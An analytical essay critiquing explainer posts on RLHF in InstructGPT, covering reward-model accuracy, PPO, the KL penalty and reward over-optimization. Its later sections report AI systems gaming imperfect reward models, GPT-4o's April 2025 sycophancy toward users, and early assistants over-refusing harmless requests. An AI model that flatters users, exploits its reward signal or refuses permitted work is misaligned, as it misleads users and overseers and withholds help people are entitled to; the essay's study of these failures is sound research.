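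The 73% is the chance that two labelers agree. Ten people form 45 pairs. If they split seven to three, 21 pairs agree among the seven and 3 among the three, so 24 of the 45 pairs agree, or 53%, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. An eight-to-two split gives 64% and a nine-to-one split gives 80%, so 73% agreement points to a majority of between eight and nine out of ten.

A more general calculation needs an assumption, namely that labelers choose independently and that each has the same probability p of picking the more popular answer, whatever the pair. Two labelers agree if both pick the popular answer or both pick the other one, so

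p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

and p is about 0.84.

The assumption is only roughly true. In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. The same formula gives p values of about 0.77 and 0.89. Agreement reached about 95% on comparisons the researchers had discussed, but those choices were no longer independent.

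At the opposite extreme, labelers might be unanimous on 46% of the pairs and toss a coin on the rest. That would also produce 73% agreement, but a labeler's average chance of picking the better answer would be only 0.73. The summarization data help distinguish the two cases. When Stiennon and colleagues used the majority choice of three labelers instead of one labeler's choice, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If some pairs were pure coin tosses and the rest unanimous, asking three people wouldn't have helped. If every pair had the same odds, and researchers were as reliable as labelers, agreement should have risen to about 78%, which is much closer to the actual result. These data come from a different task and only from comparisons that had enough labels, so 0.84 is only a reasonable estimate for InstructGPT.

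### How often the reward model is right

None of the four posts gives the reward model's accuracy, although the paper does. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on comparisons from four of them, and tested the models on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models scored the preferred answer higher in 72.4% of pairs from the labelers whose comparisons they were trained on and 69.6% of pairs from the group left out, compared with 50% for random guessing.

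A reader of the posts would probably have guessed a much higher accuracy. AssemblyAI's post describes a system "supposed to mimic human preferences", and Hugging Face's describes a model that scores any text on how well humans perceive it. Neither description would lead a reader to expect the model to get more than a quarter of the pairs wrong. Huyen's readers could have made a better guess, since they at least know that people agree with one another only 73% of the time.

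The reward model's 72.4% is close to that figure, so it predicts a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would. It could still do better. If p is 0.84, a perfect model that always picked the more popular answer would match an individual labeler 84% of the time, so roughly 12 points of the error are the model's own and the other 16 come from disagreement among people. The model's own errors matter more once a policy starts training against the score.

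The drop of about three points for the group left out is small, but the test was an easy one because all five groups had passed the same screening and worked for the same project. The paper also uses "held-out" for a separate set of labelers who produced no training data and took no screening test. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened labelers did. That figure measures agreement between people, not the reward model's performance, and the two are easy to mix up when quoting the paper.

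An average also doesn't show how much accuracy varies with the kind of pair. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model for summaries scored the original higher than a version with the people's roles swapped 97.2% of the time. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 84.1% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary pairs rose slowly, by about 1.1% when they doubled the number of comparisons and 1.8% when they doubled the size of the model.

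An example in Huyen's post, from a dataset that Anthropic published, best illustrates what these percentages mean. Somebody asks how to get their dog high. In the winning answer, the assistant says it isn't sure what the person means, and in the losing one it says that a dog should experience the world in a sober state of mind. Huyen writes that she prefers the losing answer, as many readers will, and adds that no single mathematical formulation can capture preferences this diverse.

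Bradley–Terry can represent her dissent only as a smaller gap between the two scores. It would give the same gap to a pair where everyone hesitated and to a pair where one group firmly wanted the joke and another didn't. It also can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three scores fit that pattern. *Lecture 8* lists such circular preferences among the known problems with preference data. InstructGPT's comparisons couldn't show one within a single labeler's judgments, because labelers had to rank the answers in order.

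## Checking how a post explains and justifies the reinforcement learning step

In the last stage of RLHF, a reward model scores everything the policy writes. Its preferred answer matches the labeler's choice about 72% of the time. A post that covers this stage has to describe the policy update correctly. It should also explain why OpenAI used reinforcement learning when it could have paid labelers to write more example answers.

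### One update

InstructGPT's last training stage used about 31,000 prompts, all from OpenAI's customers, with no answers written by labelers. The policy wrote 256,000 answers in 500 batches of 512, so it answered each prompt about eight times. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment, meaning that the policy gets a prompt, writes one answer, receives a reward and then starts over with another prompt.

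In the InstructGPT paper's notation, the score minus the KL penalty for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x,y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) ÷ π_SFT(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π_RL is the policy and π_SFT is the frozen SFT model. An answer's log ratio is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so training can apply the penalty token by token. Small changes add up quickly. A log ratio of 20 means the answer has become about 485 million times as likely, but in a 200-token answer this takes only a 10% or so increase in the probability of each token.

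Suppose the policy can write two pizza recipes. Recipe A is full of praise for the cook and gets the higher score, while recipe B is plainer and closer to what the SFT model would have written.

| Answer | Score | Log ratio | Net reward, β = 0.1 | Net reward, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 20 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| B | 3.0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

B wins with the larger β and A wins with the smaller one, with the order changing at about 0.067. OpenAI's diagram doesn't show β, and none of the four main posts gives InstructGPT's value, 0.02. When Ouyang and colleagues tried other values, human ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2.

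The net rewards also change during training. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, so at first every log ratio is zero and A leads by one point whatever β is. As the policy becomes more likely to write A, the deduction for A grows. The two recipes have the same net reward when their log ratios differ by the one-point score gap divided by β, which is 10 for a β of 0.1 and 50 for a β of 0.02. The log ratios in the table differ by 15, so training would make A less likely relative to B with a β of 0.1 and more likely with a β of 0.02.

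The word "penalty" can mislead. If the policy has become less likely than the SFT model to write an answer, the log ratio is negative and the answer earns a bonus. But the average log ratio over the policy's own answers, which is the KL divergence, is never negative.

The reward model's score arrives at the end of the answer, so PPO also needs a way to share out the credit among tokens. A separate model called the value function, which OpenAI started from the reward model, predicts the outcome from each point in the answer. A token's advantage is roughly how much better things turned out than the value function predicted. For each token, PPO then maximizes a quantity that *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) states as

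min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's probability now divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The clip function holds ρ between the two limits, and OpenAI set ε to 0.2. Suppose the policy gave "yeast" a 10% chance and its advantage is positive. Raising the chance to 12% increases the quantity, but raising it further gains nothing. If the advantage is negative, there is nothing to gain from going below 8%.

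Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but they compare it with different models. Clipping uses a recent version of the policy, which is updated with every batch, so small changes can add up. A token that became 20% more likely in each batch would be more than ten times as likely after 13 batches. The KL penalty uses the same frozen model throughout training, so it measures all the drift since the start.

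### The posts on PPO and the KL penalty

Hugging Face's writers corrected their KL term after Kotenkov found an error in it, but their post still contains a smaller mistake. They say that sampling from both distributions approximates the KL divergence. In InstructGPT's objective, the policy generates all the answers, and the frozen model only supplies probabilities for them. A careful reader can catch the mistake from the note under the post's diagram, which describes the sampling correctly.

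The same passage wrongly names the pretrained model as the reference. It also says that the KL term restrains the policy "with each training batch", which could make readers confuse the KL term with clipping. Using the wrong reference model may not matter much in practice. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when they used plain GPT-3 as the reference in tests of how well the model kept its older skills.

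AssemblyAI's post explains the KL penalty correctly, including that it applies to every token. Its account of PPO is less reliable. Ramponi writes that the advantage helps to update the policy by comparing the action it took with the action the previous policy would have taken. PPO compares the probabilities that the current and previous policies assign to the same token, and the advantage compares the outcome with a prediction. A reader who implemented Ramponi's description would look for a second answer from the previous policy, which PPO doesn't generate.

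Huyen writes out the objective correctly and identifies every term, but says almost nothing about how PPO works. Raschka leaves out PPO's details, and his only technical remark is that it "updates based on a single sample each time", in contrast to rejection sampling. That is true for each prompt, but an InstructGPT update used 64 answers to different prompts.

The posts all describe a single SFT model, but OpenAI trained two kinds. The one in its comparison charts was trained for 16 passes over the labelers' demonstrations. The one used as PPO's starting point and frozen reference was trained for two passes, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The charts therefore don't quite show the same model before and after PPO, though this probably makes little difference, because PPO's results weren't very sensitive to the starting model.

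### The pretraining term

InstructGPT's full objective has one more term:

γ × the average of log π_RL(x) over pretraining text

Here x is a piece of text from the data that GPT-3 originally learned from. The term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. OpenAI added it because PPO alone damaged skills that GPT-3 already had. Ouyang and colleagues report these scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt:

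| Test (higher is better) | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

OpenAI tried the simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty, on the smallest model. With β raised to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't fully recover, and the reward dropped a lot. Mixing in pretraining text, with γ at 27.8, recovered most of the lost performance and reduced the reward only slightly. "InstructGPT" normally means the version trained this way.

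Two of the posts get the source of the extra data wrong. The policy trained on random samples of GPT-3's pretraining data, eight for every answer it wrote. Hugging Face says the additional gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the parameters) came "from the human annotation set". AssemblyAI says OpenAI mixed the gradients of the SFT model with those of the PPO model. Both descriptions suggest that the policy trained again on the labelers' demonstrations. The error matters to anyone copying the method, because a few thousand demonstrations are a poor substitute for the text from which the model learned to translate French.

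Huyen gets this right. She names the pretraining distribution and explains that the term keeps the policy from getting worse at completing text.

### Goldberg's arguments for reinforcement learning

Explaining why reinforcement learning helps is harder than explaining how it works. Huyen says she hasn't seen a foolproof argument for why RLHF beats SFT alone, and lists three hypotheses from a note by Yoav Goldberg (2023). She calls them the diversity, negative feedback and hallucination hypotheses. She gives all three the same weight, but Goldberg doesn't believe the first, thinks the second is part of the answer, and calls the third the core reason.

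The diversity hypothesis starts from the fact that supervised training pushes the model towards the labeler's exact words. In Huyen's example, somebody asks the model to name a language and the labeler has written "Spanish", so the model is penalized for answering "Java", though a scorer could accept both. Goldberg finds this argument intuitive but not very convincing, because supervised training works well in practice despite this problem.

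*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives the idea some support. It presents a simple mathematical model in which training on correct demonstrations still makes the learner forget earlier tasks, because the learner also fits the demonstrations' style. The model is linear and outputs a single token, so it shows how the harm could arise but not how large it is in a chatbot.

The name of the hypothesis can also mislead students about the results. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF, using GPT-4 in place of human judges. They found that RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better but produced less varied outputs. A reward model can score many wordings highly even if the policy doesn't use them.

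The negative feedback hypothesis is that demonstrations only show good answers, while a scorer can also mark an answer as bad. Goldberg borrows an argument from learning theory. A careless teacher who picks all the examples can leave out important ones, so the learner settles on a wrong rule, but a learner who can test that rule by asking questions will find the mistake. This is a good argument for comparison data but a weaker one for PPO, because DPO also learns from the answers labelers rejected.

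Goldberg avoids part of this problem by defining reinforcement learning broadly, as any method that uses an external scoring function. Huyen doesn't mention his definition, so a reader of her list could easily take his arguments as a defense of PPO in particular.

### Teaching a model to make things up

The hallucination hypothesis comes from a talk that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of PPO's inventors, gave at UC Berkeley in April 2023. Goldberg says his note mostly repeats Schulman's argument in more words. According to Huyen, Leo Gao of OpenAI had made the same point in December 2021.

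Suppose a labeler writes a correct answer to a question about an obscure battle. If the pretrained model already has the facts, supervised fine-tuning trains it to use them. If it doesn't, fine-tuning still trains it to answer confidently. The model may only memorize that one answer, which does little harm. But fine-tuning is meant to generalize, and here that means training the model to state facts it doesn't have. The labeler can't avoid this because nobody knows exactly which facts the model has.

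With reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and loses reward if the answer is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 2. If the model would be right with probability p, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) on average, so the best policy is to answer when p is above two thirds and say "I don't know" otherwise. This requires some internal signal of how likely the model is to be right. Schulman believes language models have one, which Huyen calls a big claim.

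Goldberg says that his argument "provably holds", but it proves only that supervised training creates an incentive to hallucinate. It doesn't show how much hallucination this incentive causes, or that RLHF removes it. His remedy needs a scorer that recognizes made-up facts. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on the judgments of people who might not recognize them either, and OpenAI had told those people to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness. Huyen reports that Schulman wanted a better reward function, since comparisons don't record why one answer is better or by how much.

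Abstaining brings its own problems. Goldberg points out that a model that never writes "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it, so some supervised training has to come first. He also worries that the model will then say it too often. Ouyang and colleagues saw something similar in InstructGPT, which said nobody could accurately predict what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. They suspect this happened because they told labelers to reward humility. But the same model invented several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

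### The hallucination figures

The InstructGPT paper reports that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Huyen says the same paper shows that RLHF made hallucination worse. Both statements can be true because the paper compares InstructGPT with GPT-3, while Huyen uses a chart in the paper to compare it with the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. On her reading, GPT-3 hallucinated most, the SFT model least, and InstructGPT came in between. If she is right, supervised fine-tuning produced all of the improvement, and the reinforcement learning step undid some of it.

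Whether "RLHF reduces hallucination" is true depends on whether "RLHF" means the whole pipeline or only the steps after SFT. OpenAI's headline figure supports the claim for the whole pipeline, but Huyen's reading of the chart contradicts it for the steps after SFT. A post that cites the 21% and 41% figures as evidence for the reward model and PPO is using the wrong comparison.

Huyen doesn't mention that these figures come from closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing an article, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Schulman's argument is about questions that the model has to answer from its own knowledge. Goldberg distinguishes these two kinds of task and says that supervised training is very effective for tasks based on a given text. A rise in closed-domain hallucination after PPO is bad for users, but it isn't evidence against Schulman's argument.

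TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that a model answers from its own knowledge, is closer to what the argument is about. Ouyang and colleagues used other trained models to judge whether each answer was true and whether it was informative, since "I have no comment" is true but useless. These are the results for the largest models:

| Prompt and measure | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
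| Ordinary questions: true | 28% | 52% | 76% | 71% |
| Ordinary questions: true and informative | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |
| With an instruction to abstain if unsure: true | 44% | 85% | 94% | 61% |
| With an instruction to abstain if unsure: true and informative | 24% | 21% | 59% | 32% |

On ordinary questions, the SFT model was barely better than GPT-3 at giving answers that were both true and informative. The models trained with PPO were far better, except the smallest, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The overall pattern is what Schulman's argument predicts. With the instruction to abstain, however, InstructGPT gave true answers less often than the SFT model did, although more of its answers were both true and informative. TruthfulQA can't settle whether Schulman is right, because its questions target popular myths, and repeating a myth isn't quite the same as inventing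 a fact.

The SFT model's low hallucination rate on closed-domain tasks might partly reflect short answers, which give it fewer chances to make things up. In a separate test, the SFT model was both the least toxic and the least preferred, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that its replies were very short or degenerate. They don't report checking whether short answers also affected the hallucination rate.

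### The missing control

Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest SFT model about 73% of the time. Raschka reproduces OpenAI's chart of such results as evidence that RLHF is "worth the trouble", but he misreads three of its lines. The prompted version of GPT-3 was given a fixed introduction with examples, whereas he says it answered several times and kept its best reply. The top two lines show PPO with and without the pretraining text, which he mistakes for two sampling procedures.

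In AssemblyAI's post, Ramponi raises a more serious objection to this evidence. The PPO model benefited from tens of thousands of rankings that the SFT model didn't get. He says that to isolate the effect of RLHF, OpenAI should have spent the same number of labeler-hours on writing more demonstrations, trained a second SFT model on them and compared it with the PPO model. He is right that the paper has no such comparison. This is probably the best criticism in any of the four posts.

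The paper reports that the SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, which strengthens the objection because it suggests that more demonstrations would have helped. Quantity alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, and labelers preferred the results to the SFT model's answers less than 30% of the time. But those collections consist largely of tasks like classification, which customers seldom asked for, so we can't infer from this comparison what another 30,000 answers to customers' prompts would have done.

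Ramponi goes too far when he says this leaves it completely open whether RLHF does a good job, because the model was clearly better by the labelers' standards after PPO. The paper leaves open whether spending the same money on more demonstrations would have achieved the same result. Computing costs would favor the demonstrations, since the reinforcement learning run for the largest model took about 12 times as much computation as its supervised fine-tuning. The study of AI feedback that Raschka cites has a similar limitation. He notes that both of its reinforcement learning models strongly outperformed purely supervised ones, but the reinforcement learning models had also learned from extra comparisons.

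### Research since 2025

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower version of the question by asking why RLHF usually beats methods like DPO that train directly on the same comparisons. In theory it shouldn't, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the policy's own answers don't add any human judgments. They proved that under ideal conditions, with policies and reward models able to represent the same preferences, both approaches produce the same model.

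They then tried both routes on summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO's update for each so that any difference couldn't come from the optimizer. One version trained on the human comparisons. The other wrote 25 summaries per post, scored them with a reward model trained on those same comparisons, and learned from the best and the worst. GPT-4o, as judge, clearly preferred the second version. Running the second procedure on a finished DPO model improved it further, without new human data.

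Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations. Nearly tripling the data with extra prompts hardly helped, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more examples. Both versions had the same penalty for drifting, so the penalty couldn't explain the whole gap. They favor the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. The reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among the policies that do well by a simple rule. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. They claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

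This also fits Anthropic's explanation, which Huyen quotes, that human feedback helps most when people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize". Most people can pick the better of two pizza recipes without being able to write either. The experiment helps to justify using a reward model, but it covers only one task, summarization. Because both versions learned from comparisons, it also doesn't answer AssemblyAI's question about demonstrations.

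In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning directly with supervised fine-tuning, looking mainly at what the model forgets. They found that when both methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier ability. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured as KL divergence on the new task. Reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the starting point because it learned from answers the model was already producing.

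*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports the same advantage and attributes it mainly to this use of the model's own answers rather than to a KL penalty. The explainer posts may therefore give the penalty too much credit when they present it as the only thing that keeps the policy close to its starting point. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) applies the idea to supervised fine-tuning by having the model generate one token at a time and learn from the result, and reports that this consistently beats ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Swamy and colleagues are more doubtful that a model's own answers have any special value, but they measured how well the model learned from preferences, not how much it forgot.

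InstructGPT's results don't fit the newer findings on forgetting very well. Its SFT model scored 65.9 on SQuADv2, while its PPO model without pretraining text mixed in scored only 52.0, so the model trained with reinforcement learning had lost more. One likely reason is that OpenAI ran PPO on top of supervised fine-tuning, while the newer studies compare the two as alternatives. PPO also trained the policy to raise its score from an imperfect reward model over 256,000 answers, which could move it far from GPT-3 even though it was trained on its own answers.

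## How reward models fail under optimization

An imperfect reward model can still usefully rank a handful of ordinary answers, but PPO keeps changing the policy in whatever direction raises the score. Eventually the easiest way to raise it further is to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

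OpenAI and Anthropic had documented the problem in three papers before the first of the four main posts appeared.

### Summaries that got worse as their scores rose

In the 2020 summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths so that some policies moved much further from the supervised model than others. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, even though the reward model predicted that people would like them more and more. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

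The paper's appendix prints eight summaries from a policy that had been optimized much too far against the reward model. In one of the original Reddit posts, a 28-year-old man had only said he would like to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and then describes a bad effect on his fitness. Other posts are about a broken fridge, a secretive girlfriend and a lost job, but all eight summaries contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and a run of three question marks, and end with a plea such as "pls halp". As Stiennon and colleagues note, the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

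Some of these habits may come from weaknesses the team found in its reward models. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the shorter version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The 1.3-billion-parameter model also favored summaries that asked for advice. When the team added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, this model scored the altered version higher about two times in three. The policy that wrote the eight summaries was trained against a reward model of that size, so its constant requests for help are probably related to this bias.

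The experiment used an earlier version of the reward model, so the final one might not have failed at the same point. Normal training did much less damage. On pairs of summaries from the finished 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the reward model of the same size agreed with labelers 62% of the time, down from 70% on pairs from the supervised model. But labelers' agreement with one another also fell, from 71% to about 60%, so the drop was mostly because the summaries had become harder to tell apart. The problem isn't limited to learned reward models. When the team optimized for ROUGE, an older word-matching metric, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

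### A reward model standing in for people

Measuring the rise and fall precisely takes an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (October 2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton, all at OpenAI, replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized policies against the proxies and used the gold model's scores to measure real quality.

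They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, with no further training of the policy. In reinforcement learning, PPO trains the policy against the proxy, and for most runs they switched the KL penalty off. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the results:

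best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficient α sets how quickly the score improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization then lowers it. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, which has the same letter.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then found that it also predicted results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

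Invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25 illustrate how the best-of-n curve behaves. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which can be solved for the number of answers, n, needed to reach each distance.

| d | KL divergence | Answers sampled per prompt | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
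| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = 2 and has fallen by a quarter at d = 3. Picking the best of 22,000 answers (d = 3) is no better than picking the best of 6 (d = 1), and picking the best of 24 million is no better than taking the policy's first answer. The proxy's score doesn't show this decline, because it rises roughly in line with d. At d = 3 it would be about three times as high as at d = 1, even though the real quality is the same.

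For the other curve, let α be 1 and β be 0.5, which are also invented values. Quality peaks at d = 2.7, a KL divergence of about 7.4, with a gain of 1.36, then declines slowly to 1.23 at d = 4. In the real experiments too, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the answers and to make them worse, so a KL divergence of 10 means quite different things for the two methods. They look much more alike when compared at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak in quality.

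### What makes the curve turn

β fell smoothly as the proxy's parameter count grew, which moves the peak further out and raises it. Halving β in the best-of-n example would double the peak's distance and height, but reaching it would take 24 million answers per prompt. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

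The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Lambert lists bigger policies among the remedies in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his RLHF Book. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, so he could still be right, but their results don't support the idea.

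Two things go wrong along the curve. The first is ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy's score equals true quality plus a random error, and the two vary equally. Choosing answers with high scores then selects for lucky errors as much as for quality, so only half of any gain in score is real. Gao and colleagues prove that the gold score would still keep rising with noise this simple, so this kind of noise can't explain why it falls.

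They mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, the longer pizza recipe in each comparison might nearly always be the better one, because the short ones leave out steps. The reward model then learns to score longer recipes higher, which works for recipes of ordinary length. But PPO pushes the policy towards recipes of twenty paragraphs, where extra length no longer makes a recipe better but still raises its score. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, where optimized policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

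Their experiment probably understates the problem. The gold model always gave the same verdict on a pair, whereas real labelers disagree. It is also an imperfect copy of human judgment, so the curves measure how far a proxy diverges from the gold model, but not how far the gold model diverges from people. Gao and colleagues call this second gap the main limitation of their work. They also warn that the curves might not hold for future models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

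### What the KL penalty prevents

The KL penalty limits how far a policy drifts, but Gao and colleagues found that it did not make the policy better at a given distance. They trained policies with penalties of various strengths and plotted the gold score against KL divergence. Policies that had reached the same divergence had the same gold score, whether or not they had trained with a penalty. The penalty only made them stop drifting sooner. Gao and colleagues compare this effect to early stopping, which means ending the training run before quality falls.

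At the same distance, policies trained with the penalty got higher proxy scores than those trained without it, but their real quality was the same, so their scores were more misleading. Gao and colleagues caution that this whole result could depend heavily on their training settings.

If the result holds, choosing the strength of the penalty means choosing where on the curve to stop, but finding the peak requires asking people, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The penalty also blocks only some failures. It can stop gibberish like the repeated "best pizza", but a slightly longer or more flattering recipe incurs almost no penalty, because the SFT model might easily have written it. Gao and colleagues note that small but well-targeted changes can alter a model's behavior substantially with only a small KL divergence.

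Lambert writes that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL distance, but Gao and colleagues looked for this effect and didn't find it. He gives no experiment for the claim, so the measured result, with its caveat, is the better one to teach.

### Anthropic's test, and a footnote to ChatGPT

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic looked for over-optimization without a gold model. They split their comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first model and used the second to check its answers. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower. Lambert, who reproduces the plot, puts the divergence at around 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were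 again more robust.

The test can catch mistakes peculiar to one half of the data, but Bai and colleagues say it isn't conclusive, because both reward models may share the same faults. Both learned from the preferences of the same pool of crowdworkers. If those workers liked long answers, both models would have learned to score long answers highly, and the two scores would rise together while the answers got worse.

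Anthropic's researchers wrote a pair of answers about how American presidential elections work to demonstrate a mistake their reward models shared. The better answer admitted to not knowing, while the worse one was confident, well written and subtly wrong. The reward models strongly favored the worse answer.

They also over-optimized a policy by accident. Early on, many of their models answered anything remotely sensitive with the same exaggerated response, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Refusing is an easy way to score well on harmlessness. The comparison data made this worse because crowdworkers in that part of the project had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the reward model learned what to avoid but very little about what a good reply would look like. The policy's harmlessness scores had risen to the top of the range in the data,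 while its helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

Users of later chatbots saw something similar and called it "too much RLHF". Lambert's example is Llama 2's chat model refusing to explain how to kill a Linux process, which just means closing a program. He thinks it is unfair to blame RLHF alone, since the developers' choice of data and their instructions to the deployed model also affected how often it refused.

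OpenAI acknowledged over-optimization on the day it released ChatGPT. It wrote in the announcement that the model was often too wordy and overused certain phrases, such as the reminder that it is a language model trained by OpenAI. It attributed this to trainers' preference for longer answers that look more comprehensive and to "well-known over-optimization issues". Footnotes there cite the papers by Stiennon and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues.

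The two causes are different faults. If trainers prefer longer answers, a reward model that favors length has learned their preference correctly, and the problem is the preference itself. Over-optimization begins when the policy writes answers longer than the trainers would like. OpenAI didn't say how much each cause contributed, but anyone writing an explainer in December 2022 could have followed the footnotes to the curves above.

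### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this general kind in a public product came more than two years later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In one exchange that Lambert reproduces, a user says they feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model calls this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

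OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update changed the model's training. The company was already combining several reward signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can click under a reply. This feedback can favor agreeable answers. The new signal and the other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

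The checks before release also failed. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, which a user copied to the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had already conceded that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

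OpenAI doesn't describe the episode as over-optimization, and whether the term fits depends on how strictly one uses it. Training raised a measure of approval but moved the model away from what OpenAI wanted, which is an example of Goodhart's law. But OpenAI published no curve showing that quality first improved and then declined during training. The new signal may have rewarded the wrong behavior from the start. If so, the episode reflects the gap that Gao and colleagues couldn't measure, between what people reward and what is good for them, and stopping the training earlier would only have produced a milder version of the same fault. The users in the trial approved of the model, and their judgment corresponds to the ground truth in the 2022 experiments.

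### Several reward models instead of one

Ensembles are the remedy researchers have tested most directly. The idea is that separately trained reward models make different mistakes. Suppose three of them score a sound pizza recipe at 2.1, 1.9 and 1.7, and score "best pizza" repeated fifty times at 4.0, 0.2 and −0.5. Using the first model alone would favor the gibberish. Using the average of the three would favor the recipe (1.9 against 1.2), and using the lowest score would favor it by much more (1.7 against −0.5).

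*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for combining reward models' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a deduction for disagreement among the models. The setup was like Gao's, with a gold model judging the results. An ensemble almost always beat a single reward model. In best-of-n sampling, with n up to 12,500, the last two rules showed no over-optimization, while the average still over-optimized when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, those two rules reduced over-optimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

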